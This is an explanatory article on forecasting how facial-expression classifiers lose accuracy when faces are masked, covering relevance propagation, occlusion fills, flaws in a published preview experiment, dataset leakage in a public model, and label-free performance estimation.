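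Without the mouth, the neutral logit rises from 1.5 to 2.1 because a visible smile is evidence against a neutral face. The mouth's total relevance for "neutral" is therefore 1.5 − 2.1 = −0.6. Since a region's relevance depends on the label, a preview needs a separate set of terms for each one. The formulas only add and subtract, so they also work on the difference between two logits. In the example, the happy logit is 3.7 above the neutral logit on the whole face and 0.3 below it without the mouth.

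Small errors matter most when two logits are close. If the preview had given a happy logit of 2.2 instead of 1.8, an error of only 0.4 would have led it to predict the wrong label. An error of the same size on the uncovered face, where happy leads by 3.7, would not change the predicted label.

### Hiding regions and running the model again

*Towards Symbolic XAI* allows the terms in the formulas to come from either of two sources. In the revised journal version, Schnake, Jafari and colleagues (2025) describe the explanations as faithful to how the model makes its predictions, but how faithful they are depends on which source is used.

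The more direct source is the model itself. One hides regions of the image, runs the model on every combination, records the logits and puts them into the Harsanyi formula, as in the worked example. On this route, A(¬mouth) equals the output with the mouth removed by definition. Writing out the terms for the eyes, the rest, and the two together makes this plain:

f(eyes) + f(rest) + [f(eyes and rest) − f(eyes) − f(rest)] = f(eyes and rest)

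Everything cancels except the logit with only the eyes and the rest of the face visible, which is 1.8. This agreement is guaranteed for every network and every face, so it is not evidence that the method can predict anything. Computing the terms already requires running the model with the mouth hidden.

Running the model once gives that number without the formula. The other runs help show why the logit falls, for instance whether the network has lost the mouth's own contribution or one that depends on the mouth and cheeks together.

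Each extra region doubles the number of subsets, so n regions have 2ⁿ. Three regions have eight subsets, which take seven runs if the output for the empty one is assumed to be zero. Each run gives the logits for all the labels, so a full analysis of 350 test faces takes 2,450 runs, which requires little compute. Ten regions have 1,024 subsets, and treating each of the 196 patches in a typical vision transformer as its own region would give about 10⁵⁹.

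Using few regions reduces computation but makes the result coarser. The three-way division counts the nose, cheeks and chin as part of "the rest", but a real mask hides them along with the mouth. A(¬mouth) therefore includes evidence that a mask would hide. A single region containing everything the mask covers would better predict the mask's effect. Sunglasses raise the same problem with the brows.

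### Tracing relevance back through the layers

The other source of terms is a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. The model runs once, on the uncovered face, and the calculation then works backwards from the logit, dividing it among the units in each layer until it reaches the image. The principle behind it is conservation. As Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, state it, the relevance in every layer must add up to the same total:

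sum of relevance in one layer = sum of relevance in the next layer = logit

In the simplest version, each unit passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 3 and received 4 from the mouth and 2 from the eyes, the mouth gets 2 and the eyes get 1.

This rule becomes unstable when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 received +4 from the mouth and −3 from the eyes. The total input is 1, so the mouth gets 4 and the eyes get −3, both much larger than the relevance being divided. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) gives a common remedy, which replaces each weight W in the network with

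W + γ × max(0, W)

for the purpose of sharing out relevance. This strengthens positive weights and leaves negative ones alone. With γ = 1 and positive input values, the contributions become +8 and −3, so the mouth gets 1.6 and the eyes get −0.6. The shares still add up to 1, but they depend on γ, which the analyst chooses. Two analysts can therefore get different values of A(¬mouth) from the same network and the same face, without either of them breaking conservation.

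Ordinary relevance propagation produces a heatmap because it merges all the relevance that arrives at each patch. Calculating the multi-order terms also requires tracking the route the relevance takes. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) introduced a way to do this for graph neural networks, which process points joined by links, such as the atoms in a molecule. A walk consists of one point from each layer, and the method calculates how much relevance flows along it. In a vision transformer, the patches are the points, and attention links every patch to every other.

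If a walk starts at a mouth patch, stays at the mouth for one layer and then moves to an eye patch, its relevance counts towards the term for the eyes and mouth together. The relevance of a walk that never leaves the mouth counts towards the term for the mouth alone. A(¬mouth) is the total relevance of all walks that never pass through a mouth patch.

A transformer with 12 layers and 196 patches has 196¹³ walks, or about 6 × 10²⁹, which is far too many to list. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* shows how to calculate the relevance of a whole subset without following each walk, by adding up the contributions layer by layer. For "not mouth", this takes a single backward calculation that discards any relevance arriving at a mouth patch. Finding the most important individual walks is a separate problem, for which *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural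 Networks* (2026) replaces exponential-time searches with polynomial-time algorithms.

The advantage of tracing is that the model runs only on the original image, so nobody has to decide what to put where the mouth was. Tracing does not save computing time on a simple preview, because hiding the mouth takes one extra run and gives all seven logits, while tracing takes a backward calculation for each label.

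### Why the traced answer can be wrong

A(¬mouth) is then only an estimate, because tracing divides up a calculation that the network made with the mouth in view, and the network might have calculated something else without it. One reason is that attention weights always add up to 1, so removing one patch shifts its attention to the others. Suppose a patch takes three quarters of its new value from the mouth, which supplies a 4, and one quarter from the eyes, which supply a 2. The result is 3.5. If the tracing rule treats the attention weights as fixed, it assigns 3 to the mouth and 0.5 to the eyes. This implies that 0.5 would remain without the mouth, but all the attention would move to the eyes and the result would be 2.

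The estimate is too low here, but it can also be too high, for instance when a unit responds only above a threshold. Suppose a unit adds its inputs, subtracts 3 and outputs zero if the result is negative. If it receives 2 from the eyes and 4 from the mouth, it outputs 3. Dividing this output in proportion to the inputs assigns 1 to the eyes, but without the mouth the unit would output 0. A network contains many such units, and there is no general reason to expect their errors to cancel.

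A lemma in an appendix to *Towards Symbolic XAI* links tracing and hiding. The two give the same terms if, for every set of regions, the walks that stay inside the set have a total relevance equal to the model's output with only that set visible. This follows because the Harsanyi formula works out the terms from those outputs, and no other terms would add up to them. For the set made up of the eyes and the rest of the face, the condition is that the traced A(¬mouth) equals the model's output with the mouth hidden. The lemma therefore assumes what a user of the preview would want to know. According to another appendix, walk relevance is not strictly exact, so how close it comes has to be tested, and the paper does this on faces.

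Conservation does not guarantee an accurate estimate either. In the attention example, the relevance of the mouth and eyes adds up to 3.5, as it should, but the estimate is still wrong by a factor of four. Conservation is a minimum requirement that is easy to check by adding up all the terms and comparing the total with the logit.

Some applications fail even this check. Nishankar and colleagues studied hierarchical vision transformers, which progressively merge small patches into larger ones. When they extended existing rules to five of these networks in the obvious way, the relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times too large. The heatmaps still looked right, because the highest-scoring pixel can be in the correct place even when the total is meaningless. Published rules for plain vision transformers avoid this failure.

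Nishankar and colleagues also found that when pictures show large, centred objects, a fixed blob that ignores the image can do extremely well on a test of whether the highest relevance score falls on the object. Faces in expression datasets are usually large and centred too, so a heatmap that highlights the mouth is weak evidence that its relevance scores are right.

Plain transformers have a different problem. They add a position code to each patch before the first layer, and some of the relevance that flows back belongs to this code. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that ignoring the position codes in such networks breaks conservation. The distinction between content and position matters for a mouth patch because a mask changes its content but not its position.

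### What to put in place of the mouth

Hiding regions avoids the errors of tracing, but a convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so the hidden region must be filled with black pixels, a blur, a flat colour or invented content. Each choice can give a different logit, and therefore different terms. In the worked example, if a program filled the gap with a faint smile and A(¬mouth), the happy logit with the mouth hidden, was 3.5 instead of 1.8, the mouth's total relevance would fall from 3.4 to 1.7, even though the network and the original face were the same.

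Blacking out part of an image is simple, but the black pixels can themselves influence a network's answer. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of everyday photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. As more patches disappeared, the network increasingly gave a few unrelated labels, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", apparently because the pattern of black squares resembled those objects. Its answer often changed even when they removed the least relevant patches first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its wrong answers had little to do with what was still visible.

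The networks that classified most masked CK+ faces as angry may have made a similar error. If a black rectangle over the mouth raises the anger logit, the Harsanyi formula assigns the mouth negative relevance for anger, when it was the rectangle that had positive relevance.

Jain and colleagues also tested how much the fill affects explanations. They compared eight fill colours using LIME, a method that estimates the importance of each part of an image by switching parts on and off at random. For the ResNet-50, the lists of most important parts for different colours agreed barely more than random lists would.

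Vision transformers can instead leave out the patches altogether. Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer used this way mostly kept its original answers even when large parts of the image were missing, and that its wrong answers were at least related to the subject. The improvement depends on dropping the patches, and a transformer that receives black patches can still go wrong. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a vision transformer that correctly labels a brain scan "tumor" but changes its answer to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant areas and leave the tumour visible.

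Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting the logits after the network computes them. They multiply the logits by a matrix and add a constant to each, choosing the matrix and constants so that the corrected answers for images with missing parts match the original answers for the complete images. With seven expression labels, this takes only 56 numbers. The correction was often as good as or better than retraining the network, and often better than changing a transformer to ignore the missing patches. The second comparison suggests that ignoring patches may not remove all of the bias, at least on medical images.

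However, the correction could make a preview of masks underestimate the loss, because it is designed to bring the network's output close to what it would be if nothing were missing. Fitting it to faces without mouths would make it compensate for the lost smile as well as for the black rectangle, which would hide some of the loss that the preview is supposed to estimate. Fitting it to faces with unimportant areas removed would be safer, but the rectangle might have a different effect there.

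Retraining has a related drawback because it produces a different network, and a mask may impair that network much less than the classifier someone plans to use. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a network has learned nothing about inputs unlike its training data, so its output on them depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers it started from. They worked with text, but the 30 CK+ networks that varied so widely on sunglasses fit the same description. Their remedy is to include examples with parts removed in the training data, which lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points. Jain and colleagues found that retraining on images with half the patches removed also made ResNet-50 much steadier.

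Blurring an area seems gentler than blackening it, but may leave enough information to recognise the expression. *IBO* (2024), which compares fills for images of tissue, notes that a blur obscures information without eliminating it. A blurred grin can still appear as a wide, pale band, and a blurred open mouth as a dark patch. The logit would then fall too little, and the mouth would seem less important than it is. Filling the area with the average colour removes this information but leaves a flat patch that no real face has.

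Inpainting fills the gap with content computed from the surroundings. *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) found that images with inpainted parts stayed closer to the original data than images with masked pixels did. The result depends heavily on the program, though. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) measured how far altered photographs differed from real ones in the features that a classifier detects. The difference was 6.7 for the inpainting program LaMa and 56.5 for DeepFill, an older one. It was 30.5 for patches of average colour, which were therefore more realistic by this measure than DeepFill's inpainting.

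A realistic fill may also restore what the researcher meant to remove. Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips in a photograph, but the mask left traces of their edges, and the program LaMa redrew the rose hips from these. When the researchers widened the mask to hide the traces, LaMa filled the area with background. The shape of the gap can also reveal what was removed, just as the outline of a drawn mask may reveal an open jaw. In a photograph of a band-aid, LIME identified the band-aid as the most important part when the researchers used LaMa with a widened mask, but not when they used any of eight simple fills.

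Faces are a harder case than rose hips. The most plausible thing below a nose is a mouth, so an inpainting program can hardly replace it with background. If raised cheeks lead the program to draw a smile, the network receives the evidence again, and A(¬mouth) will be close to the original logit. If the program draws closed, relaxed lips, it adds evidence for "neutral" that was not in the original picture. Either way, the result is the logit for a face with a different mouth, not for a face whose mouth is hidden.

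None of these fills imitates a mask. Dropping patches probably comes closest to measuring the effect of the hidden information alone. In Abate and colleagues' tests, this effect accounted for the smaller part of the loss. Even a perfect estimate of that effect could miss most of the loss if the classifier was not trained on masked faces.

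## Testing the preview on faces with the mouth or eyes removed

*Towards Symbolic XAI* tests the preview on FER2013 faces, using a Base-size vision transformer that its maker had adapted to label expressions. The researchers calculate two numbers for each face. For the first, A(¬mouth), they find the mouth in the original photograph with a segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to a part of the picture, and then run the relevance calculation. For the second, they use an inpainting program to replace the mouth and run the network on the altered picture. They plot the two numbers against each other, do the same for the eyes, and report a correlation for both regions.

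The result is informative only if the relevance came from tracing. If it came from hiding regions and running the network again, the plot only compares two ways of removing a mouth. Tracing could have failed, so a correlation is some evidence that its errors are not large enough to make the estimate useless.

The strength of this evidence is hard to judge because the preprint's text gives neither a correlation coefficient nor the number of faces. If the coefficient were 0.6, the 95% interval with 20 faces would run from about 0.21 to 0.82, a range that includes both a nearly useless preview and a good one. With 500 faces, it would run from 0.54 to 0.65. The code repository for *Towards Symbolic XAI* lists the notebooks behind most of the figures, but no entry mentions the preview test.

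The preprint also calls the output on the altered face a "prediction" and mentions logits only in its tests on text. The output is presumably a logit, since relevance usually divides up the logit. If it were a probability, the points would bunch together near 100%, where a large change in the logit hardly changes the probability.

### A correlation that needs no explanation

A face with a very high happy logit will often still have a fairly high one after the mouth is removed. Any number that rises with the original logit will therefore correlate with the output on the altered face, even if it contains no information about the mouth.

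The invented faces below show how far this can go. The "estimate" is half the original logit, a rule that ignores the mouth entirely.

| Face | Original happy logit | Estimate (half of it) | Logit without the mouth | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The rule predicts that face 5 will lose the most and face 1 the least, but the correlation between its predicted drops and the actual ones is exactly zero. The estimate still has a correlation of 0.97 with the logit without the mouth, so a high correlation with that logit doesn't show that the rule can predict the drop.

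A(¬mouth) is likely to rise with the original logit in the same way, because it is part of that logit. If the network takes most of its evidence from outside the mouth, A(¬mouth) will be nearly the whole logit. That may well be true here. Wierzbowski (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of selected tools in recognizing emotions from facial photos*, trained a vision transformer of the same size on FER2013 and made heatmaps for one picture of each expression. The transformer's heatmaps spread across the whole face, while a convolutional network's concentrated on the eyes, brows and mouth. Seven pictures are weak evidence, but they suggest that the original logit would be a strong alternative predictor to A(¬mouth).

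The usual remedy is a partial correlation, which asks whether A(¬mouth) still tracks the altered output among faces with the same original logit. Writing A for the preview, C for the output on the altered face and U for the original logit, it is

r(A, C given U) = [r(A,C) − r(A,U) × r(C,U)] / √[(1 − r(A,U)²) × (1 − r(C,U)²)]

Suppose A and C each have a correlation of 0.9 with U. If the correlation between A and C is 0.81, their partial correlation controlling for U is 0, and the preview adds nothing beyond the original logit. If the correlation between A and C is 0.85, the partial correlation is 0.21, and at 0.95 it is 0.74. A published correlation of 0.85 between A and C would therefore not show how much the preview adds without the other two correlations.

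Comparing predicted drops with actual drops is also flawed, because both are measured from the same original logit. If that logit is unusually high for an unrelated reason, both drops are larger. Even if A, C and U were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the two drops would have a correlation of 0.5.

The experiment's data allow a better check, because it removed the eyes as well as the mouth. The original logit of a face is the same in both cases, so it cannot by itself predict which removal will do more damage. If A(¬eyes) is well above A(¬mouth) on one face and slightly below it on another, the outputs on the altered faces should differ in the same way. The separate correlations for the eyes and the mouth do not show this, since the original logit could produce both.

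Pooling the expressions could also create a correlation. Happy faces are easy and probably get high logits for the right label, while fearful faces are hard and probably get low ones. A plot of both groups would slope upwards even if A(¬mouth) did not predict differences within either group. In that case, a user who knew only the average loss for each expression could predict the loss equally well.

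### From one logit to a forecast of accuracy

Correlation does not depend on the scale of the numbers. Estimates of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with outputs of 3, 5 and 7, although they are too low by 2, 3 and 4. To correct them, a user would need outputs from some faces with the mouth removed, which the preview is meant to avoid. Tracing makes errors of scale likely, because its results depend on settings the analyst chooses, such as γ.

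Estimating how often the network will be wrong requires more than one logit per face. A user could calculate A(¬mouth) for all seven labels, take the highest as the predicted answer, and count how often it matches the true label. The plotted comparison does not include this step.

The omission matters because some of the variation in a plot of logits may have no effect on accuracy. If a sharp, well-lit photograph raises all seven logits by 2, it raises both the preview and the output on the altered face, which strengthens the correlation, but the network's answer stays the same because the order of the labels does not change. A preview could track this shared variation very well and still predict poorly which faces will change label.

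Overall accuracy can also be easier to forecast than the result for each face. Suppose the preview wrongly predicts that 10 faces out of 100 will change from right to wrong, and misses 10 others that do. Its forecast of overall accuracy would still be exactly right. A weak correlation would therefore not prove the method useless for someone who only wants the average. Errors in a consistent direction would harm such a forecast, but a correlation coefficient does not measure them.

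Another limitation is that all the faces went through one network. A buyer choosing among networks like the 30 that differed widely on CK+ faces in sunglasses would want to know which will lose the least when faces are covered. The preview would help with that choice only if its average were lower for the networks that lose more. A correlation across faces within a single network does not show this, because preview scores may not be comparable between networks.

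### An erased mouth is not a mask

Inpainting removes the mouth without adding an object. The altered picture has no straight edges, large blank surface or straps, so the test cannot show whether the preview predicts the damage they cause. That damage can be considerable, since even a clear visor lowered the CK+ networks' scores by 7 points.

The calculation also can't account for how a network reacts to white cloth, because A(¬mouth) is based entirely on what the network does with the uncovered face. The preview can therefore make a network that has never trained on masks look safer than it is.

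The inpainting may also make the preview look more accurate than it is. The more often the program fills the gap with a new smile, the more the output on the altered face repeats the original logit, and the more easily any number that follows the original logit will correlate with that output. If the program instead draws relaxed lips on every face, the output falls below A(¬mouth), but the correlation will not drop if the shortfall is similar on each face.

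The region that the calculation drops also differs from the region that the inpainting replaces. Wierzbowski describes the standard version of this transformer as enlarging a picture to 224 by 224 pixels and cutting it into 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide. A FER2013 picture is only 48 pixels wide, so one patch covers about 3.4 of its pixels in each direction. A rectangle around a mouth, 16 original pixels wide and 7 high, has the area of fewer than 10 patches but touches at least 15. Relevance tracing works with whole patches, while an inpainting program can follow the outline of the lips. Depending on how one assigns the edge patches, "not mouth" either drops some of the surrounding skin or leaves in part of the mouth.

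Real masks and sunglasses cover more of the face than just the mouth or the eyes. One could calculate the preview for larger regions, but the reported correlations are for the mouth and the eyes and may not hold for larger ones. Removing a larger region changes the network's calculation more from the one it made on the whole face, which leaves more room for error in the tracing.

### The evidence from sentences

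The numerical evidence on removal in *Towards Symbolic XAI* comes from a language model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The word-removal test deletes words in an order based on their relevance and records how the logit changes. If the relevance values are good, the logit should hardly change when the words that matter least are deleted, and should change quickly when those that matter most are deleted. The paper summarises its tests in a table, which makes them easier to judge than a scatter plot without a correlation coefficient would.

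These tests measure only whether an explanation ranks words in the right order, so relevance values of 3, 2 and 1 score the same as 30, 20 and 10. The preview needs the sizes of those values to be right as well. Removing a word is also cleaner than removing a mouth. The remaining words can be joined, and language models often process short, clumsy sentences, but a photograph must have something where the mouth was.

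A second test is closer to the preview because it uses relevance to predict accuracy. It looks at sentences of the form "A but B", such as "the plot is thin but the acting is superb", in which the verdict usually comes after "but". The researchers found a pattern in the relevance of 36 such sentences and used it to predict how a change to sentences of this type would affect accuracy on 410 of them. Accuracy fell by 0.24 percentage points.

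The 0.24-point drop is one sentence out of 410, since the model was right on 347 before the change and 346 after it. This agrees with a forecast that little would happen, but such forecasts are often right by luck, because many small changes to a sentence don't change a classifier's answer. The net figure also doesn't show how many answers changed. One sentence may have gone from right to wrong, or eleven may have done so while ten went from wrong to right, in which case the change had more effect than the total suggests.

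The percentages for the smaller sample raise a minor doubt about its size. The paper reports 83.9% and 93.5%, which match 26 and 29 sentences out of 31. No whole number of sentences out of 36 gives either percentage.

The "A but B" test shows that the method can recognise something a model can do without. Someone worried about masks also needs the method to predict large losses in accuracy, because the interesting cases on faces are those where the model needs the mouth. The test would be much more persuasive if the relevance pattern had also identified a change that should lower accuracy by, say, 20 points, and accuracy had then fallen by about that much.

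### A network that had seen most of the faces

The network in the face experiment has a public card on Hugging Face, a site where people share trained models. The card lists an accuracy of 90.92% on 25,170 test images, with 3,595 or 3,596 images of each expression. That accuracy would be extraordinary on FER2013, for which *Facial Expression Recognition with Deep Learning* (2020) gives 75.2% as the highest test accuracy published by then.

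FER2013 does not contain that many images of most expressions. It has only 547 disgusted faces, so a test set with 3,596 of them must consist largely of repeats. In *Data leakage after using RandomOverSampler*, the user litvan quoted the code responsible and asked the network's author about it. The code first balances the dataset by duplicating randomly chosen pictures of the rarer expressions, a step called oversampling. It then splits the pictures at random, with 60% for training and 40% for testing, so copies of one photograph can end up in both sets.

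The card does not name its dataset, but the numbers match FER2013 exactly. Happiness is the most common expression, with 8,989 pictures. Bringing all seven expressions up to that number gives 62,923 pictures, and 40% of that, rounded up, is 25,170. Since 8,989 is the number of happiness pictures in the whole of FER2013, the author apparently pooled the official test images with the rest.

The table below gives estimates, based on these counts, of how many test images had a copy in the training set. They assume that the program kept every original and drew the extra copies at random. The last two columns compare the results on the card with those of Wierzbowski's transformer, which had the same general design and reached 71.30% overall on FER2013's separate validation images.

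| Expression | Pictures in FER2013 | Average copies after balancing | Test images with a copy in training (%) | Correct on the card (%) | Correct in Wierzbowski's test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 547 | 16.4 | nearly 100 | 100 | 72 |
| Surprise | 4,002 | 2.2 | 68 | 94 | 85 |
| Anger | 4,953 | 1.8 | 55 | 90 | 67 |
| Fear | 5,121 | 1.8 | 53 | 85 | 48 |
| Sadness | 6,077 | 1.5 | 40 | 86 | 62 |
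| Neutral | 6,198 | 1.5 | 38 | 86 | 70 |
| Happiness | 8,989 | 1 | 0 | 94 | 88 |

About half of the test images had a copy in the training set. The network classified every disgusted face correctly, as one would expect if it had trained on nearly all of them. The gap between the two networks is smallest for happiness, the only expression whose images did not need duplicating.

Leakage can account for most of the difference. Suppose a network correctly classifies every picture it trained on and does as well as Wierzbowski's on the rest. It would score about 86% on the card's test set, whereas Wierzbowski's network would score about 70% on equal numbers of each expression. That gap accounts for 16 of the 21 points of difference. The remaining 5 may come from differences in training or from photographs already duplicated in FER2013.

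The author, who signs as Dima, agreed that oversampling before the split often causes leakage, but replied that altering the training pictures reduces it here. During training, the code rotates each picture by a random angle of up to 45 degrees and sometimes sharpens it. Dima says the network learns well from these altered samples and classifies completely unseen pictures better than a network trained without oversampling.

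Although rotation makes it harder for a network to memorise exact pixels, a rotated photograph still shows the same person with the same hair and lighting, and it keeps the same label, even if that label is wrong. About one rotation in nine is smaller than 5 degrees, which barely changes a picture 48 pixels wide. The perfect score on disgust, the expression with by far the most copies, also suggests that the alterations did not solve the problem. Dima may still be right that oversampling produces a better network, but testing this requires a test set that contains no training pictures.

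Dima also mentioned the alternative of leaving the dataset unbalanced and giving errors on rare expressions more weight during training. Wierzbowski did this, altered the pictures in more varied ways, and got 71.30% accuracy. Another Hugging Face user, trpakov, reports 71.16% on test images for a similar transformer trained on FER2013 (*Vision Transformer (ViT) for Facial Expression Recognition Model Card*). The network in the preview experiment is probably much closer to 71% than 91% accurate on people it has not seen.

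### What the leak does to the preview result

A preview predicts what one particular network will do, so it can be tested even on a network affected by leakage. A(¬mouth) and the output on the altered face come from the same network with the same weights. If the traced estimate tracks the output, it does so whether the network learned general facts about smiles or memorised thousands of photographs. The inflated 90% therefore does not refute the correlation.

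It does limit which faces the correlation applies to. Under the same assumptions as before, about 70% of the distinct photographs in FER2013 were in the training set. Even a happy face, which had only one copy, had a 60% chance of being there. Choosing faces from the official test set would not have helped, because the author had pooled those images too. The quoted code fixes the random seed for the oversampling but not for the split, so other researchers would struggle to work out which faces were left out of training.

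Removing a region may also affect memorised faces differently. A network that has trained on a photograph many times can partly recognise it from the hairline, the background or a watermark, so its logit for the right label would be high and would remain fairly high without the mouth. On an unfamiliar face, the logit would be lower and might depend more on the expression. A plot of both kinds of face would have one cluster high on both axes and another low on both, producing a correlation even if the preview were useless within each cluster. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. Plotting the faces the network trained on separately from the rest would reveal it, if someone could recover the split.

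The leak matters most when the preview is used to forecast accuracy. A forecast that subtracts an estimated loss from 91% would start about 20 points too high for new people. The estimated loss could also be wrong, because it would come from faces on which the network could use cues other than the expression. trpakov's network would be a better choice for repeating the experiment, provided that its training did leave out the test images. Drawing masks and sunglasses on the same faces would also show how much of the loss the preview misses when there is an object in the picture.

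## Other ways to forecast the loss

Relevance patterns are only one way to estimate how well a classifier will do on covered faces. Other methods need different images and model access, and not all of them produce an accuracy figure.

| Method | Pictures needed | Access to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview from traced relevance | uncovered faces | weights and internal calculations | estimated logits for each face |
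| Drawn coverings | labelled uncovered faces | answers | accuracy for each expression |
| Thresholded confidence | labelled uncovered faces and unlabelled covered ones | probabilities | estimated accuracy |
| Attribution monitoring | unlabelled faces of both kinds | depends on the attribution method | how much the attributions have changed |

### Drawing the covering and running the model again

The most direct method is to draw a mask on every labelled test picture, run the classifier again and count the right answers. This takes one run per picture for each covering, or 6,136 runs for a mask and a pair of sunglasses on RAF-DB's 3,068 test images. It gives the accuracy for each expression directly, without converting logits into a forecast.

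*Towards Symbolic XAI* argues that blocking out parts of a picture can create unnatural artefacts. A solid black or white patch adds sharp edges, unlike the shadows and objects that a model can usually handle. This is a good objection to black rectangles but a weaker one to drawn masks, because real masks have edges too.

Drawn masks don't forecast the loss reliably where they differ from worn ones. The result may also depend on the mask, since a network that works well with a pale blue surgical mask may not work well with a black cloth one. Drawing several masks and reporting the range of results would address this with little extra work, but it would not forecast the loss from things nobody thought to draw, such as a scarf or a hand.

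### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Someone with photographs of real mask wearers but no labels for them can't measure accuracy, but can check how confident the classifier is. The simplest estimate is the average of the highest probability on each face. Because modern networks are usually overconfident, this tends to be too high. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence, which counts faces instead. It uses a confidence score s and a threshold t, chosen on labelled uncovered faces so that

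share of uncovered faces with s < t = error rate on uncovered faces

The same threshold then gives the forecast:

estimated error on covered faces = share of covered faces with s < t

The score can be the highest probability or the negative entropy, Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is higher when one label has most of the probability.

Suppose a classifier is right on seven of ten uncovered faces, and its highest probabilities on the ten are 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.49 and 0.41. With a threshold of 0.62, three faces fall below it, as many as the classifier got wrong, though they need not be the same three. On ten masked faces, the highest probabilities are 0.93, 0.85, 0.71, 0.64, 0.60, 0.55, 0.52, 0.47, 0.38 and 0.33. Four are above 0.62, so the estimated accuracy is 40%. Averaging the ten probabilities would give an estimate of about 60%.

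Garg and colleagues tested the method on photographs, handwritten digits and text. On most changes in the data, its estimates were off by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points on average. The errors were larger when the test pictures showed new kinds of object from the same broad classes as the training data. In those tests, the entropy version was off by 6.6 to 18.3 points and average confidence by 22 to 30, even after the researchers rescaled the logits to reduce overconfidence. Masked faces probably resemble this harder case, since a masked happy face belongs to a familiar class but looks unlike anything in the training set.

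Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind works for every change in the data. For example, masked disgust looks much like masked anger. Suppose a classifier labels 100 such faces as angry, each with a confidence of 0.9. Most of the labels are right if the wearers are angry and wrong if they are disgusted, but the pictures and confidences could be nearly identical in both cases. Anyone forecasting the loss must therefore assume something about how common each emotion is among the wearers.

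The error could be large on a network like those in the CK+ experiment. The best of them labelled 221 of 350 fully masked faces angry. If its confidence was above the threshold on those faces and below it on the rest, the method would have estimated an accuracy of 63%, when the true figure was 26%. Garg and colleagues also found, in a simplified model with one reliable and one unreliable cue, that the estimated accuracy was too high when the reliable cue became weaker in the new data. Hiding the mouth may well have this effect.

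Another approach is to train two networks on the same data from different random starting points and use the share of faces they label differently as the estimated error. This fails if both networks label most masked faces as angry, because their labels then match but are wrong. It also gives both networks the same estimate, which would be a serious flaw for the CK+ networks because their accuracy on faces in sunglasses varied widely.

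### Newer estimates of accuracy without labels

Several 2026 papers try to fix these weaknesses, mostly on data other than faces. One weakness is using the same threshold for every label. Networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, which matters for a dataset as unbalanced as FER2013. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOVAL, a tool that adjusts confidence separately for each class. It can therefore estimate how many faces of each expression the classifier will recognise, as well as overall accuracy. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, it reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification. The adjustments still come from the original kind of data, so a correction fitted to uncovered disgusted faces may be wrong once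 a mask hides the wrinkled nose.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* that a model's own outputs are a poor guide to its performance once the data change, so they add a second model. Their method, FRAP, combines the classifier's probabilities with those of CLIP, a general model trained on pictures and text, and measures how well the classifier agrees with the combination. Its average error was 6.53 points, only slightly better than the next best method's 6.72. With a different general model, SigLIP, the error was 7.32. The gain might be larger on masked faces, because a general model was presumably trained on many images of masks and may not share a specialised network's tendency to classify masked faces as angry. But the general model would also need to be good at recognising expressions.

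A model's mix of predictions can also signal errors. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the mix of labels in the training data as a reference for the detector's predictions. Most of its error estimates were within 10 percentage points of the truth, and they did not clearly worsen as the mix of predictions changed. Average confidence was more sensitive to such changes. A simple version of this check would have worked on the masked CK+ faces. Only 50 of the 350 faces were angry, so at least 171 of the 221 "angry" answers had to be wrong, which means an error rate of at least 49%. This calculation doesn't use the label of any individual face. The true error rate was 74%. The check requires knowing roughly how common each expression is, which is harder in a waiting room than in a balanced test.

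The people and the pictures may change together. A clinic that starts requiring masks during a flu outbreak will see more masks and probably fewer smiles. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that research on estimating performance without labels has mostly made strong assumptions about where a change comes from. For example, one common technique gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new data. It can adjust for fewer smiles, but it can't adjust for masks if the labelled set contains no masked faces.

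### Watching for a change in the attributions

Attributions, the scores that explanation methods give to parts of an input, can also be used to monitor a model. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, calculates them for a set of familiar examples and a set of new ones, then trains a second classifier to tell the two sets of attributions apart. The measure of change is the second classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random new example above a random familiar one. An AUC of 0.5 means it can't distinguish them, and 1 means it always can. The second classifier also shows which attributions changed most, so on faces it could reveal that a network had stopped relying on the mouth.

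In a test on artificial data, two inputs gradually became correlated with each other. The AUC from attributions correlated at 0.99 with the strength of this change, compared with 0.18 for a classifier trained on the raw inputs. However, comparing the model's predictions before and after the change did almost as well, at 0.97. In another test, on US income data, a social group absent from the training set made up a growing share of the new data. The correlation with that share was 0.98 for attributions and 0.99 for a standard statistical test on the inputs.

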